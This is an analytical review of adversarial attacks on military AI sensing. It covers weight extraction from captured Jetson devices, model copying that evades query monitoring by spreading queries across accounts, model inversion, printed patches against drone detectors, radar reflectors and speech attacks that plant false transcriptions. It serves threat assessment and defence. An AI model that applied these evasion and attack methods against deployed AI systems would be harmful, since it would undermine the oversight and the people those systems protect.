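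Encryption would make an attacker's work harder, but laboratory results suggest that it may not be enough. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) distinguished 15 popular network architectures by the electromagnetic signals from a Jetson Nano, an older member of the Jetson family. *BarraCUDA* (2023), by the same five researchers, showed that someone who had the hardware could also recover weights from the Nano and the newer Orin Nano.

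Collecting and preparing the measurements took 11 or 12 days for the Nano and two days for the Orin Nano. Each weight then took five or six minutes to compute. At five minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than nine years, but a thousand machines sharing the work would need less than four days. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which is not possible for an attack drone.

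To use this method, the attacker must know the network's architecture in advance and have both a second identical device and a target that still runs, which may rule out a drone that has just exploded. The owner can also update its other drones, but the RAND experiment gives reason to doubt that routine retraining would help much. In that experiment, an attack built on a model with the same data and architecture was only 2 points weaker than one built on the target model itself.

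An enemy cannot obtain every model by capturing equipment. The models in the RAND scenario search imagery on Blue's own network, well behind the sensors, so Red would not obtain them from a crash. An assessor therefore has to find out where each model physically runs before deciding how much the enemy could know about it.

### Familiar designs and copies made through queries

An enemy can guess a good deal about a system without capturing anything. Zhang and colleagues note that developers tend to converge on the same designs, so anyone who learns that Blue has an image-recognition system can be fairly sure what type of network it uses. If Blue's developers adapted a public base model, Red can download the same model and use it to develop an attack. The RAND experiment was set up so that Red guessed wrong whenever it lacked information, so its results understate how well an attacker with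 a good guess could do. But armed forces seldom publish which base models they use, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how many systems this affects.

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it queries. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues studied this in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), presented at a military communications conference in Bath. They point out that a copy lets an enemy develop and test evasion attacks without the target seeing anything unusual.

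The attackers targeted a model that read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. PRADA, an established defence, protected the model by checking for unnatural patterns in an account's queries once that account had sent at least 50. The attackers could send up to 2,500 queries. When one account sent them all, the defence flagged 46.2% of them and raised no false alarms. When the attackers split the queries across 400 accounts, each account sent only six or seven, and the defence flagged none.

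When the researchers then pooled the queries from every account, the defence caught 83.1%. They also had the attackers hide their queries in harmless traffic, which made up 99% of the total. The defence still flagged 99.3% of the attack queries, but only about 1% of its alarms were genuine. Since attack queries were also 1% of the traffic, the defence must have been flagging nearly all of it.

These scores measure whether the defence noticed the attack, not how good the copy was, and a digit reader is far simpler than a military detector. The last attack would also involve about 250,000 queries, which a network's operators might notice for other reasons. The threat is most plausible for AI services that many users share across a military network, but an outsider would first have to obtain hundreds of accounts on that network. Someone with a captured device that still works can query it unmonitored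 as often as they like.

### What a captured model reveals about its training data

A captured model may also leak information about its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, advises testers to attack an AI component's confidentiality and privacy as well as its integrity and availability. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues at the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corporation and West Point built a tool for testing confidentiality and privacy in this way, which they describe in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025).

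The tool runs a model inversion attack to reconstruct images for each class that the target model recognises. It then passes the images to other AI models, including some that describe pictures in words, to find out how much an enemy could learn. It averages the four resulting percentage scores. An average below 55 counts as low risk, 55 to 65 as medium and above 65 as high.

On everyday photographs in ten classes, the risk depended on the target's architecture. VGG16, a widely used network, scored 69, which is high, while MobileNetV2 scored about 64 and ResNet50 about 56. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not significantly change the results.

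The researchers then trained a VGG16 model on pictures of military vehicles in five classes: air defence, tanks, self-propelled artillery, and the BMP and BTR families of armoured vehicle. They ran the tool once with its general settings and once after adapting its image generator and descriptive models to military vehicles.

| What the score measures | General settings | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| How often written descriptions of the images lead to the right class | 14.64 | 27.66 |
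| How often an AI model matches the images to the right class name | 25.84 | 33.18 |
| How often a separately trained classifier recognises the images | 100.00 | 97.00 |
| How well a new model trained with the images classifies the original data | 23.28 | 26.33 |
| Average | 40.94 | 46.04 |

Both averages count as low risk, and even they overstate the attack's success. Guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, so with general settings three of the four scores are close to chance or below it. The classifier's perfect score raises the average. Shumaker and colleagues attribute that score to the process, which saves only images that the target model already classifies correctly. The adapted version also used the target's own training data, which a real enemy would be trying to recover.

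This is weak support for the fear that an enemy could recover a useful picture of secret training data from a captured detector, but it does not rule out the possibility. The vehicle model was right only about 70% of the time, against 95% for the VGG16 model trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers think this partly explains the lower scores. A more accurate detector might reveal more. The descriptive models also struggled with military vehicles, and newer ones would probably do better.

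## Whether an attack works outside the laboratory

Even if a pattern is computed with full knowledge of a model, a printer must reproduce it, a crew must fix it to a vehicle, and a camera must record it from a height and angle that the crew cannot choose. An attack that works on image files usually loses some of its effect during these steps, a loss known as the digital-to-physical gap. Patches meant to hide vehicles from aircraft are a good test of this gap because several teams have tried them on image files and a few have printed them.

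### Losses between the file and the sensor

A file can specify colours that no printer can produce. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the scanned colours were on average 46% less vivid than those specified. They then computed two kinds of patch, one from an even spread of digital colours and one from colours their printer could produce. In simulation, the printable patch did better against three of the 11 models and worse against three, with no clear difference on the other five. So duller colours don't necessarily weaken an attack if the attacker allows for the printer's limits when computing the pattern.

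A printed patch also needs a flat surface. In a digital image, a researcher can lay a patch across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but those parts of a real truck don't form a flat surface.

Resolution removes much more. Let R be the number of coloured elements across the patch, s the patch's width in metres, and g the width of ground that one pixel covers. Then:

pattern elements per image pixel = R × g / s

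In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a patch 2 metres wide has 256 elements across it, and each pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground. That makes 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 elements per pixel. The camera averages away detail finer than about two elements per pixel, so most of the fine pattern never reaches the model. The patch is about 36 pixels across, so about 1,300 pixels represent the file's 65,536 elements.

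The simulated drone camera gets this resolution from a height of about 40 metres. To keep all 256 elements at two per pixel, the patch would have to be 7.2 metres wide, which is too wide for a vehicle's roof. The designer can use fewer, larger blocks of colour, but this leaves less freedom to find a pattern that works.

The camera's angle also matters, because a patch lying flat on a roof looks half as long from 60° off the vertical. The table gives simulated results for the printable patch against one model, SegFormer-B0, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. The researchers had full access to this model when they designed the patch. They counted an attack as successful if the model outlined the vehicle adequately without the patch but not with it.

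| Condition | Range | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Height, seen from nearly overhead | 19–30 m | 69% |
| | 30–40 m | 18% |
| | 40–50 m | 7% |
| | 50–63 m | 4% |
| Angle from the vertical | 0–10° | 29% |
| | 30–40° | 7% |
| | 60–70° | 0% |
| Time of day | Morning | 17% |
| | Midday | 12% |
| | Evening | 11% |

Light made much less difference than height or angle. The exact percentages matter less than the steep fall, because the simulated weather was always clear and the results come from only three vehicles.

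Apart from optical effects, an attack also loses effectiveness when one pattern has to work in many images. Someone editing an image file can compute a pattern for that image alone, but a vehicle crew has to print one pattern for every picture an aircraft might take. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference on 24 simulated overhead images. Patches computed separately for each image succeeded every time, while a single printable patch meant for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42%. If a paper reports only patches tailored to individual images, a vehicle crew could not carry out the attack it describes.

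### Separating the pattern from the object

Any patch large enough to cover part of a vehicle will make the vehicle harder to recognise, whatever pattern is on the patch. To measure what a computed pattern adds, researchers need a size-matched control, which is a patch of the same size in the same place without that pattern. The net success rate is the success rate with the computed patch minus the rate with the control.

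Subtracting the effect of an ordinary marking can greatly reduce the effect attributed to an adversarial patch. Shrestha and colleagues tested a printable patch on four object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. The patch made one detector lose 5.3% of vehicles, but an ordinary cargo marking of the same size made it lose 4.9%, so the patch's computed pattern added only 0.4 percentage points. The pattern added no more than 2.6 points on any of the four detectors.

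An earlier Dutch-led study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), added patches digitally to aircraft in overhead images and used random coloured noise as its control. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) ran a similar digital test on cars. Both used average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The last column below shows the loss in average precision caused by the random pattern divided by the loss caused by the computed one.

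| Study | Patch | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Random loss as share of computed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Small, on the aircraft | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 | 10% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Large, on the aircraft | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Large, beside the aircraft | 100 | 99.0 | 83.3 | 6% |
| Woo and Lee | On the car's roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 72% |
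| Woo and Lee | Three strips around the car | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Woo and Lee | Two strips beside the car | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 | 37% |

The Dutch baseline is 100 by definition, because the team treated whatever the detector found on unaltered images as the correct answer.

The large patch in the Dutch study had the largest apparent effect of the three, and half of that effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The small patch, a tenth as long and a tenth as wide as the box around the aircraft, is better evidence that the computed pattern works, because noise of that size did little. In Woo and Lee's control for the roof patch, random noise did nearly three-quarters as much damage as the computed pattern. This suggests that the pattern was not the main cause of that patch's effect, although Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns were the main cause of the drop in their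 test.

Adhikari and colleagues did not print any patches, but they expected a printed patch to have a similar effect because they had simulated rotation, noise and changes of contrast while computing it.

### RAND's trial in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an outdoor test by a RAND team, which drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a drone filmed it. In some of the 22 video sequences, there were patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The drone flew at up to 400 feet (122 metres) and shot most of the footage from that height.

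The target models were four versions of one standard detector, three of which had extra training, each on a different set of overhead images. The attacker had complete knowledge of the target. When the team added patches to image files, detection fell to nearly zero on all three models that Zhang and colleagues discuss. The printed patches affected the models only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that, the camera could not record the pattern clearly enough.

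Even when the attack disturbed the models' detections, it did not hide the Jeep. In the examples from 100 feet, the models marked the Jeep as two objects, so an analyst reviewing those detections would still have found it.

In their accounts of the trial, Hartnett and colleagues call the printed attacks "entirely ineffective", while Zhang and colleagues report the limited effect at low height. Both can be right if an attack counts as effective only when it hides the vehicle. An assessor should count the two accounts as one result, because they describe the same day's filming.

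The trial was also rough. None of the models had learned to recognise a Jeep in the desert, and one often labelled it a building even without a patch. The team computed its patches from three existing sets of overhead images. Two showed urban and semi-urban areas, but the third, drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert, was much closer to the test. Sun glare, dust and trees interfered with both the detector and the patch. Hartnett and colleagues say they judged some results by eye and did not try to explore the possible settings systematically. They defend the imperfect match between the models and the test site as realistic, since armed forces will often use AI in places unlike its training data. That is a fair point, but the mismatch makes it harder to tell how much of the patches' failure came from the printing and how much from the new surroundings.

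From this, Zhang and colleagues argued that at real surveillance distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, and so could only protect something that rarely moves. But the size needed depends on the width of ground that each pixel covers, which a longer lens can keep small from far away, whereas they extrapolated from 100 feet as if distance itself were the limit. In satellite images with 30 centimetres to a pixel, like those used to train one of the RAND models, a patch would need to be about 11 metres wide to span the same 36 pixels as in the example above. That is much smaller than a football field but still too big for a vehicle, so their conclusion about mobile targets holds for such images.

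They also suggested a defence based on the same weakness. Because a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them, the defender can enlarge or shrink each image, run a detector suited to each size, and compare the results.

### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how often a model would detect a moving vehicle if a patch fooled it in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would detect the vehicle in 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. They judged this enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation makes an important assumption, stated in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

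Real frames are unlikely to behave like that, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. If the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. Detections still average one frame in 100 over the long run, but they bunch together.

The difference could matter a good deal to the crew. If frames were independent, the vehicle would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of going ten seconds undetected, and at 50 kilometres an hour it would travel about 46 metres between detections. If each failure of the patch instead lasted a full second, the failures would come about 100 seconds apart, and the vehicle would travel about 1.4 kilometres between them at the same speed. But bunching has a disadvantage for the crew, because software may dismiss a single detection as a false alarm but is less likely to dismiss 30 in a row.

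The 99% could also be an average of results that differ between vehicles or viewpoints. A pattern might work perfectly from overhead and fail from the side, which would hide the vehicle from one drone and leave it continuously visible to another. The figure of 3.3 seconds therefore mainly illustrates that video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle, while a single satellite photograph gives one.

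### Printed patches that did work

The strongest field evidence on the other side comes from an Australian study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), in which Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on or around three real cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their roof patch was a sheet of paper 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The alternative was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car so that a driver could park between them.

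They measured how far each patch lowered the detector's score for the car, which expresses its confidence that an object is there.

| Patch and place | Random pattern, on files | Computed pattern, on files | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 29% lower | 71% lower | 66–80% lower |
| Strips, side street | 22% lower | 81% lower | 25–57% lower |
| Roof, car park | 51% lower | 88% lower | 25–79% lower |

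On the side street, the roof patch was essentially as effective printed as it was digitally. The two measures differ slightly, since the digital one averages over every car in the test images and the printed one covers two cars, but there is no sign of the collapse that RAND saw. The strips were much less effective outdoors than in digital images, and the roof patch's effectiveness in the car park varied greatly from car to car.

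A patch can lower a car's detection score without hiding the car. In the car park, the white car's score fell by only 25%. At that rate, a car that scored 0.9 without a patch would still score about 0.67, well above the team's detection threshold of 0.5. Du and colleagues also compared patched cars only with bare ones and never printed a random pattern. Random patterns added to car-park image files lowered scores by 51%, twice the white car's loss, so the white car's result is no evidence that the printed pattern itself had any effect. The side-street results are much harder to explain without such an effect.

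These patches worked when RAND's did not because the Australian team had better conditions in nearly every respect. They computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it, taken from the same height, and tested it against a detector that already worked well there. They also filmed from no higher than 60 metres. A force hiding a launcher would have to guess the height, camera and model that the enemy would use. The Australian trial therefore gives a reasonable idea of the danger when the force guesses well, and RAND's of what happens when it guesses less well.

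### One set of measurements, cited on both sides

Woo and Lee appear to add a second successful field trial. They report that the strips worked best in digital files and the roof patch worked best when printed. They sensibly suggest that this is because the roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with the car.

Woo and Lee's printed results are the same as Du and colleagues'. The scores match to three decimal places in every setting, as do the numbers of video frames, and the caption of the results table cites Du and colleagues. Only the digital tests are new. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite Du and colleagues as evidence that attacks survive printing, and Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a large gap. An assessor who counted papers would therefore count the same tests on three cars twice, once for each conclusion.

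The finding about placement also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee rank the strips first on files because the strips lowered the detector's scores by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. But the roof patch was already slightly ahead on files by average precision, which is closer to what a user of the detector would notice.

Their advice on weather has the same problem. Like Du and colleagues, they found that adding simulated snow, rain and fog while computing a patch made it less effective at lowering scores. But in their table, patches computed with simulated weather lowered average precision more than those computed without it in every comparison, on both clear images and images with weather added. These tests therefore do not settle whether an attacker should prepare for bad weather, and neither team reports testing printed patches in real rain, snow or fog.

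### Twenty-one photographs and no successes

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch, but tested it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small object close to the camera can fill as much of the picture as a large one far away, so a photograph of a model can reproduce the resolution of a view from an aircraft, but not a full-size vehicle's surface, the air between the vehicle and the camera, or the aircraft's movement.

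The team took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the patch and one without. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height fell within the range of the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the patch.

It would be easy to conclude that the patch fails once printed, but the researchers worked out how high the true success rate could be, given no successes in n independent trials:

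highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21 this gives a limit of 13.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 21 failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, which is below the limit, so the test could not rule out that prediction. At that rate, the team should have expected two or three successes and would have seen none about 7% of the time.

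Even this overstates the strength of the test, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as one trial, the highest plausible success rate rises to 35%, and a patch that worked 12.1% of the time would still have about a 40% chance of producing no successes. The researchers estimate that a proper test would need on the order of 100 pairs. No successes in 100 independent trials would lower the highest plausible rate to about 3%.

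The patch worked in one photograph, which was taken from closer than the simulated range. This is consistent with the simulation, where the patch worked best from low down, but one success is not enough to estimate a success rate.

RAND's trial has a similar weakness. Its 42 gigabytes of footage show one Jeep on one property, so the thousands of frames are not independent tests. The Australian trial that succeeded with three cars has the same weakness. A small trial can show that an effect is possible under its own conditions, but if it finds nothing, the attack may never work or may still work often enough to worry about.

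### Painted vehicles and patterned ground

Newer methods try to overcome these losses by using more of the scene. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) place the pattern around the target and leave the target uncovered. They report powerful results in real scenes and good transfer between detectors. They describe this as the first physical attack of its kind on aerial detection, although Du and colleagues had used an earlier version of the idea when they laid strips around cars. Those strips lost much of their effect outdoors, which is a reason for caution.

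Other researchers cover the whole vehicle. Woo and Lee's review includes a 2025 camouflage method designed to cope with conflicting viewpoints and changes of light. Covering the whole vehicle addresses a weakness of the roof patch, which is barely visible from the side. Resolution still limits the method, because the pattern has to fit on the vehicle. A crew also cannot peel off paint when the enemy updates its model. Before relying on a claim of robustness, an assessor would want to see tests on full-size vehicles at several sites and heights, and a comparison with the same vehicle in ordinary paint.

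The height at which patches stop working is also less reassuring now than when RAND filmed its Jeep. Zhang and colleagues were considering surveillance from thousands of feet up or many miles away, well beyond the 100 feet at which the effect ended. Small drones with their own recognition models, like the Russian ones recovered in Ukraine, can fly much lower. A patch may still give little protection against a strike drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 30 metres in about a second, and it has probably chosen its target well before then. But a small drone that hovers at 40 metres and searches a tree line is in much the same position as the camera on the tenth floor in Australia, where the printed roof patches cut the detector's scores by two-thirds or more.

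## Whether an attack is better than decoys, camouflage or jamming

A patch that hides a truck from a drone at 40 metres may be a poor choice, because the army already has nets, decoys and jammers. An assessor must therefore compare a computed attack with the best simple method available for the same effort. This requires figures for cost and time as well as success, and DARPA's SABER programme measures both. Few academic papers make the comparison. Zhang and colleagues examined it for radar and recorded speech, and their results are less one-sided than the headline figures suggest.

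### Reflectors against radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds its image from echoes, so a printed pattern has no effect on it. To disturb the image, Red must reflect the radar's pulses back or transmit signals of its own. Zhang and colleagues focused on corner reflectors, three-sided metal shapes that appear as bright spots. They are cheap and portable, and one a foot (30 centimetres) wide can produce an echo strong enough to obscure nearby objects.

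The team trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, using an existing data set that places MSTAR's vehicle images in wider radar scenes. They then added simulated reflections and measured average precision.

| Test | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

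On a few images, the team also had a computer try every position for three reflectors. The best arrangement clustered them near a single vehicle, which a soldier might have done without a computer.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor choice for Red because Blue can retrain its model, and because even simple software can find the bright spots, which Blue may then send a camera to inspect. They also concluded that AI adds no vulnerability to radar that an enemy would exploit in practice. However, the retrained model could score 56% only because the vehicles were still recognisable beneath the reflections. The original model failed because it had never seen a vehicle with a reflector on it, which is a weakness of the AI. The conclusion therefore depends on Blue noticing the problem and retraining in time. The team did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could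 completely hide a scene from both people and machines.

Transmitters are more powerful, because they can insert noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image and so deceive analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues argued that "it makes no operational sense" for Red to settle for noise that fools only the AI. But Red would have to track the radar very accurately to use transmitters, and the team left the question of how well they would work to a specialised study.

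### Static and a computed attack on speech

The speech test compared a computed attack with simple methods. In the scenario, Blue intercepts Red's radio messages and uses one AI model to identify the speaker and another to transcribe the words. Red wants to defeat both models while its own listener still understands the message. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a model identified the speaker.

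| Change to the recording | Speaker identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | |
| Lower volume | 75% | 7 |
| Computed attack | 70% | 12 |
| Added static | 56% | 26 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% | 50 |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Cutting it by 10% reduced accuracy significantly, and people could not hear the difference. This simple method did about four times as much damage as the computed attack.

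The comparison was unfair to the computed attack, though, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription models, and the 12-point loss in identifying speakers was a side effect. On transcription, the attack worked every time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and direct access to the audio file. In one example, the team recorded "we plan on retreating" and the model transcribed it as "continue forward". Red could use static to make a transcript worse, but not to control its wording. Red would gain much more from planting a false order than from hiding who was speaking, and the study did not compare the methods on that task.

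The computed attack was also harder to detect. In a plot of simple statistical features, recordings with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, while the computed ones were much harder to tell from the originals. Blue could therefore build a filter for the simple methods. It could also convert every recording to the same low sampling rate before identifying the speaker, which would remove most of the best-performing method's advantage.

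The attack helps Red only if it survives transmission. When the team sent altered and unaltered recordings over a small radio, the received audio was too noisy for the transcription model to work in either case. This is weak evidence about the attack, but it suggests that ordinary radio noise can protect Red from a weak transcription model without any attack. FAKEBOB, a later attack, succeeded 70–100% of the time through the air in a quiet laboratory and 34–68% of the time when transferred to other models. Zhang and colleagues thought that attacks of this kind could be approaching military relevance.

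### Fooling the machine only, or people as well

A net hides a vehicle from people as well as software, and it goes on working after the enemy changes its model. A computed pattern usually fools only the model, and a colourful patch may even catch an analyst's eye. Which is better depends on how much of the imagery people examine for themselves. Let m be the chance that the model misses the vehicle, q the share of images that people check regardless of what the model found, and s the chance that a person who looks will see the vehicle. Then:

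chance of going unseen = m × (1 − q × s)

Suppose a patch defeats the model 90% of the time but never fools a person, while a net defeats each of them 80% of the time. If people check 5% of the images, the patch hides the vehicle in 86% of them and the net in 79%. If people check half, the patch hides it in only 45% and the net in 72%. With these invented figures, the net is the better choice once people check more than about 14% of the images. Zhang and colleagues assumed that Blue's analysts could examine only a small percentage, so their scenario is fairly favourable to attacks that fool only the AI.

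Such an attack is more useful in other situations, such as when Red's own troops need to recognise the vehicle or understand the message. An attack that people do not notice may go undiscovered for longer. If it produces false detections, the analysts who check them will find nothing there and may stop trusting the system. Jamming may not work against a weapon that recognises its target from a picture, because the weapon does not depend on a radio link.

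### Why a majority vote can fail

The main technical reason Zhang and colleagues expect these attacks to fail is sensor fusion. A printed patch on a launcher does not change a radar image or an intercepted radio signal. *AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on attacking infrared cameras, describes visible-light patterns as ineffective against sensors that record heat.

The benefit of an attack depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose each of three sensors independently detects a launcher 90% of the time. If the system uses a majority vote, requiring two of the three to agree, it will find the launcher 97% of the time. If Red defeats one sensor completely, both of the others must succeed, and the rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is worse than one working sensor alone. A system that accepts a detection from any sensor would still find the launcher 99% of the time, but it would raise far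 more false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the any-sensor rule does so about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for a majority vote. Blue therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about decoys, which exploit the any-sensor rule, or concealment, which exploits the majority vote.

Real sensors also tend to fail together. One example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car had lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and a camera. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of the official investigation, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, and whenever the label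 was "other", the software assumed that she was standing still. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The car did not use a vote, and seems to have relied on whichever sensor had the latest detection. The crash is good evidence that a case the designers did not expect can defeat several sensors at once, but nobody was attacking the car, so it cannot show how often an enemy could cause this. The researchers recommended keeping a running record of each object and matching new detections to it even when the label changes. Uber later made a similar change, which the investigators said would have prevented the collision.

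### Attacks on several sensors at once

In a study RAND published in December 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks were "currently limited to a single modality", meaning one type of sensor. That was already out of date. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled a car's camera and lidar together, and a 2024 study in which researchers used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar.

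More recent work has moved closer to the military case. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports physical trials in which a patched car consistently evaded both visible-light and infrared detectors from several angles and against different backgrounds, though only within a limited range of conditions. In *MEC-Patch* (2026), Huang, Nie and colleagues expect CDUPatch, among other methods, to break down when wind, sunlight or temperature changes. They propose a more stable design, but they tested it in simulation and have an interest in finding fault with rival methods. Neither patch was designed to defeat radar or radio interception, the other two sources in RAND's scenario.

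An attacker may not need to defeat every sensor, because some fusion models depend mainly on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors that combine a car's cameras with its radar. Heavily blurring the front camera's images lowered both detectors' average precision by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar's data points lowered it by only about 3%. The researchers explain that such models often propose objects from the camera images first, then keep only the radar data that matches.

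The camera result may understate the problem. One detector's score levelled off at around 0.35 under several kinds of heavy blur, but the researchers altered only the front view, so much of the remaining score may have come from the car's other cameras. The blurring also required no knowledge of the model, so a crude method was again enough. However, the test was a simulation on recorded driving data, and nobody attacked both sensors together.

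In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Only a few examined sensor fusion, and most tests used recorded data or simulation. Many researchers recommended fusion as a defence against their own attack without testing it. There is therefore little evidence either that fusion protects a system or that attacks can defeat it. According to *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a combined attack on several sensors is harder than an attack on one, but an attack on one can still affect the fused result.

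These findings apply only partly to military surveillance. A car's sensors travel together and see much the same scene at the same moment, whereas Blue's radar, camera and radio receiver may be on different aircraft that pass over hours apart. A single object would have to work against all of them from different directions. But Red can use a different method for each sensor, such as a patch for the camera, a shed for the radar and radio silence for the receiver. Zhang and colleagues' argument means that Red cannot rely on a patch alone, but a patch could still help as part of a larger effort. An assessor would then have to ask whether the shed already makes the patch unnecessary.

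### How long an attack stays useful

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis repeatedly found ways to defeat each other's radio and radar equipment. Both sides kept using equipment they knew the enemy could defeat. The advantage went to whichever side was quickest to recognise that a device had stopped working, withdraw it and issue a replacement. They applied this to AI as a three-step cycle.

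| Step | What the defender does | RAND's estimate of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that something is defeating the AI | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Patch | Develops a software fix, countermeasure or new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Redeploy | Installs the fix and trains people | Hours for software, weeks for people |

From this, they concluded that an attack can be used only once if Blue discovers it. But discovery is the hardest step when the attack hides something, because analysts have nothing to review when the model misses a launcher, whereas jamming often shows up as noise on a screen. Blue can be alerted by disagreement between sensors, for example when radar shows a vehicle where the camera's model finds none. Sensor fusion can therefore help Blue discover an attack even when fusion does not defeat the attack.

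Patching can also take longer than the radar test suggests. The team in that test could simulate as many reflectors as it needed to retrain the model, but in wartime somebody must first collect and label real pictures of whatever the enemy has done. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, warned in 2024 that if retraining took six months, the enemy could change its appearance the next day and defeat the model again.

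The outcome depends on two speeds. If Red changes its pattern every A days, and Blue's fix reaches the field D days after each new pattern appears, then:

share of the time the attack works = D / A, up to a maximum of 1

If Red repaints its trucks every month and Blue takes six months to update its model, the paint always works. If Blue takes two weeks, the paint works about half the time. This assumes that each new pattern is as good as the last, which is less likely if Blue trains its model on many random patterns in advance. Red also has to repaint every truck, while Blue can copy one update to all its drones.

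This problem is smaller for an ordinary net. Blue can train a model to find netted vehicles, but the net still conceals much of what the model would need to see. A computed pattern is the better choice only if its extra effect is worth having for the short time it lasts. That may be true for a single important operation, but a computed pattern is harder to justify for vehicles that need protection every day.

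### Tyres and stripes

The best-known wartime cases involve simple alterations, and no public account of them describes a pattern computed against a particular model.

In autumn 2023, satellites photographed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remarks as American confirmation of that purpose. In the passages it quotes, she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. But she did not name a weapon or give a measured effect, so her remarks do not show that the tyres protected any bomber.

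Some observers thought the tyres were instead meant to protect against drones physically. Oleniak, in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, reports the view that heat mattered more than appearance, because the Storm Shadow cruise missile homes in on its target with a thermal camera. Such missiles compare the camera's image with a stored reference image, which does not necessarily involve a model trained on data, so even proof that the tyres worked against them would be weak evidence about the systems studied in most adversarial machine learning research.

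Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and dark patches on warships in its Black Sea Fleet. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* infers that the ships' paint was very likely meant to break up the shape that a missile searches for, but adds "at least that's the idea".

Since late May 2026, photographs on social media have shown Russian army trucks with white patterns over their green paint. By early June, The War Zone had identified two designs, one of zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. Unlike a camouflage net, the paint makes a truck easier for a person to see, so it can work, if at all, only against machines. That makes it a useful test of whether such a method is worth having.

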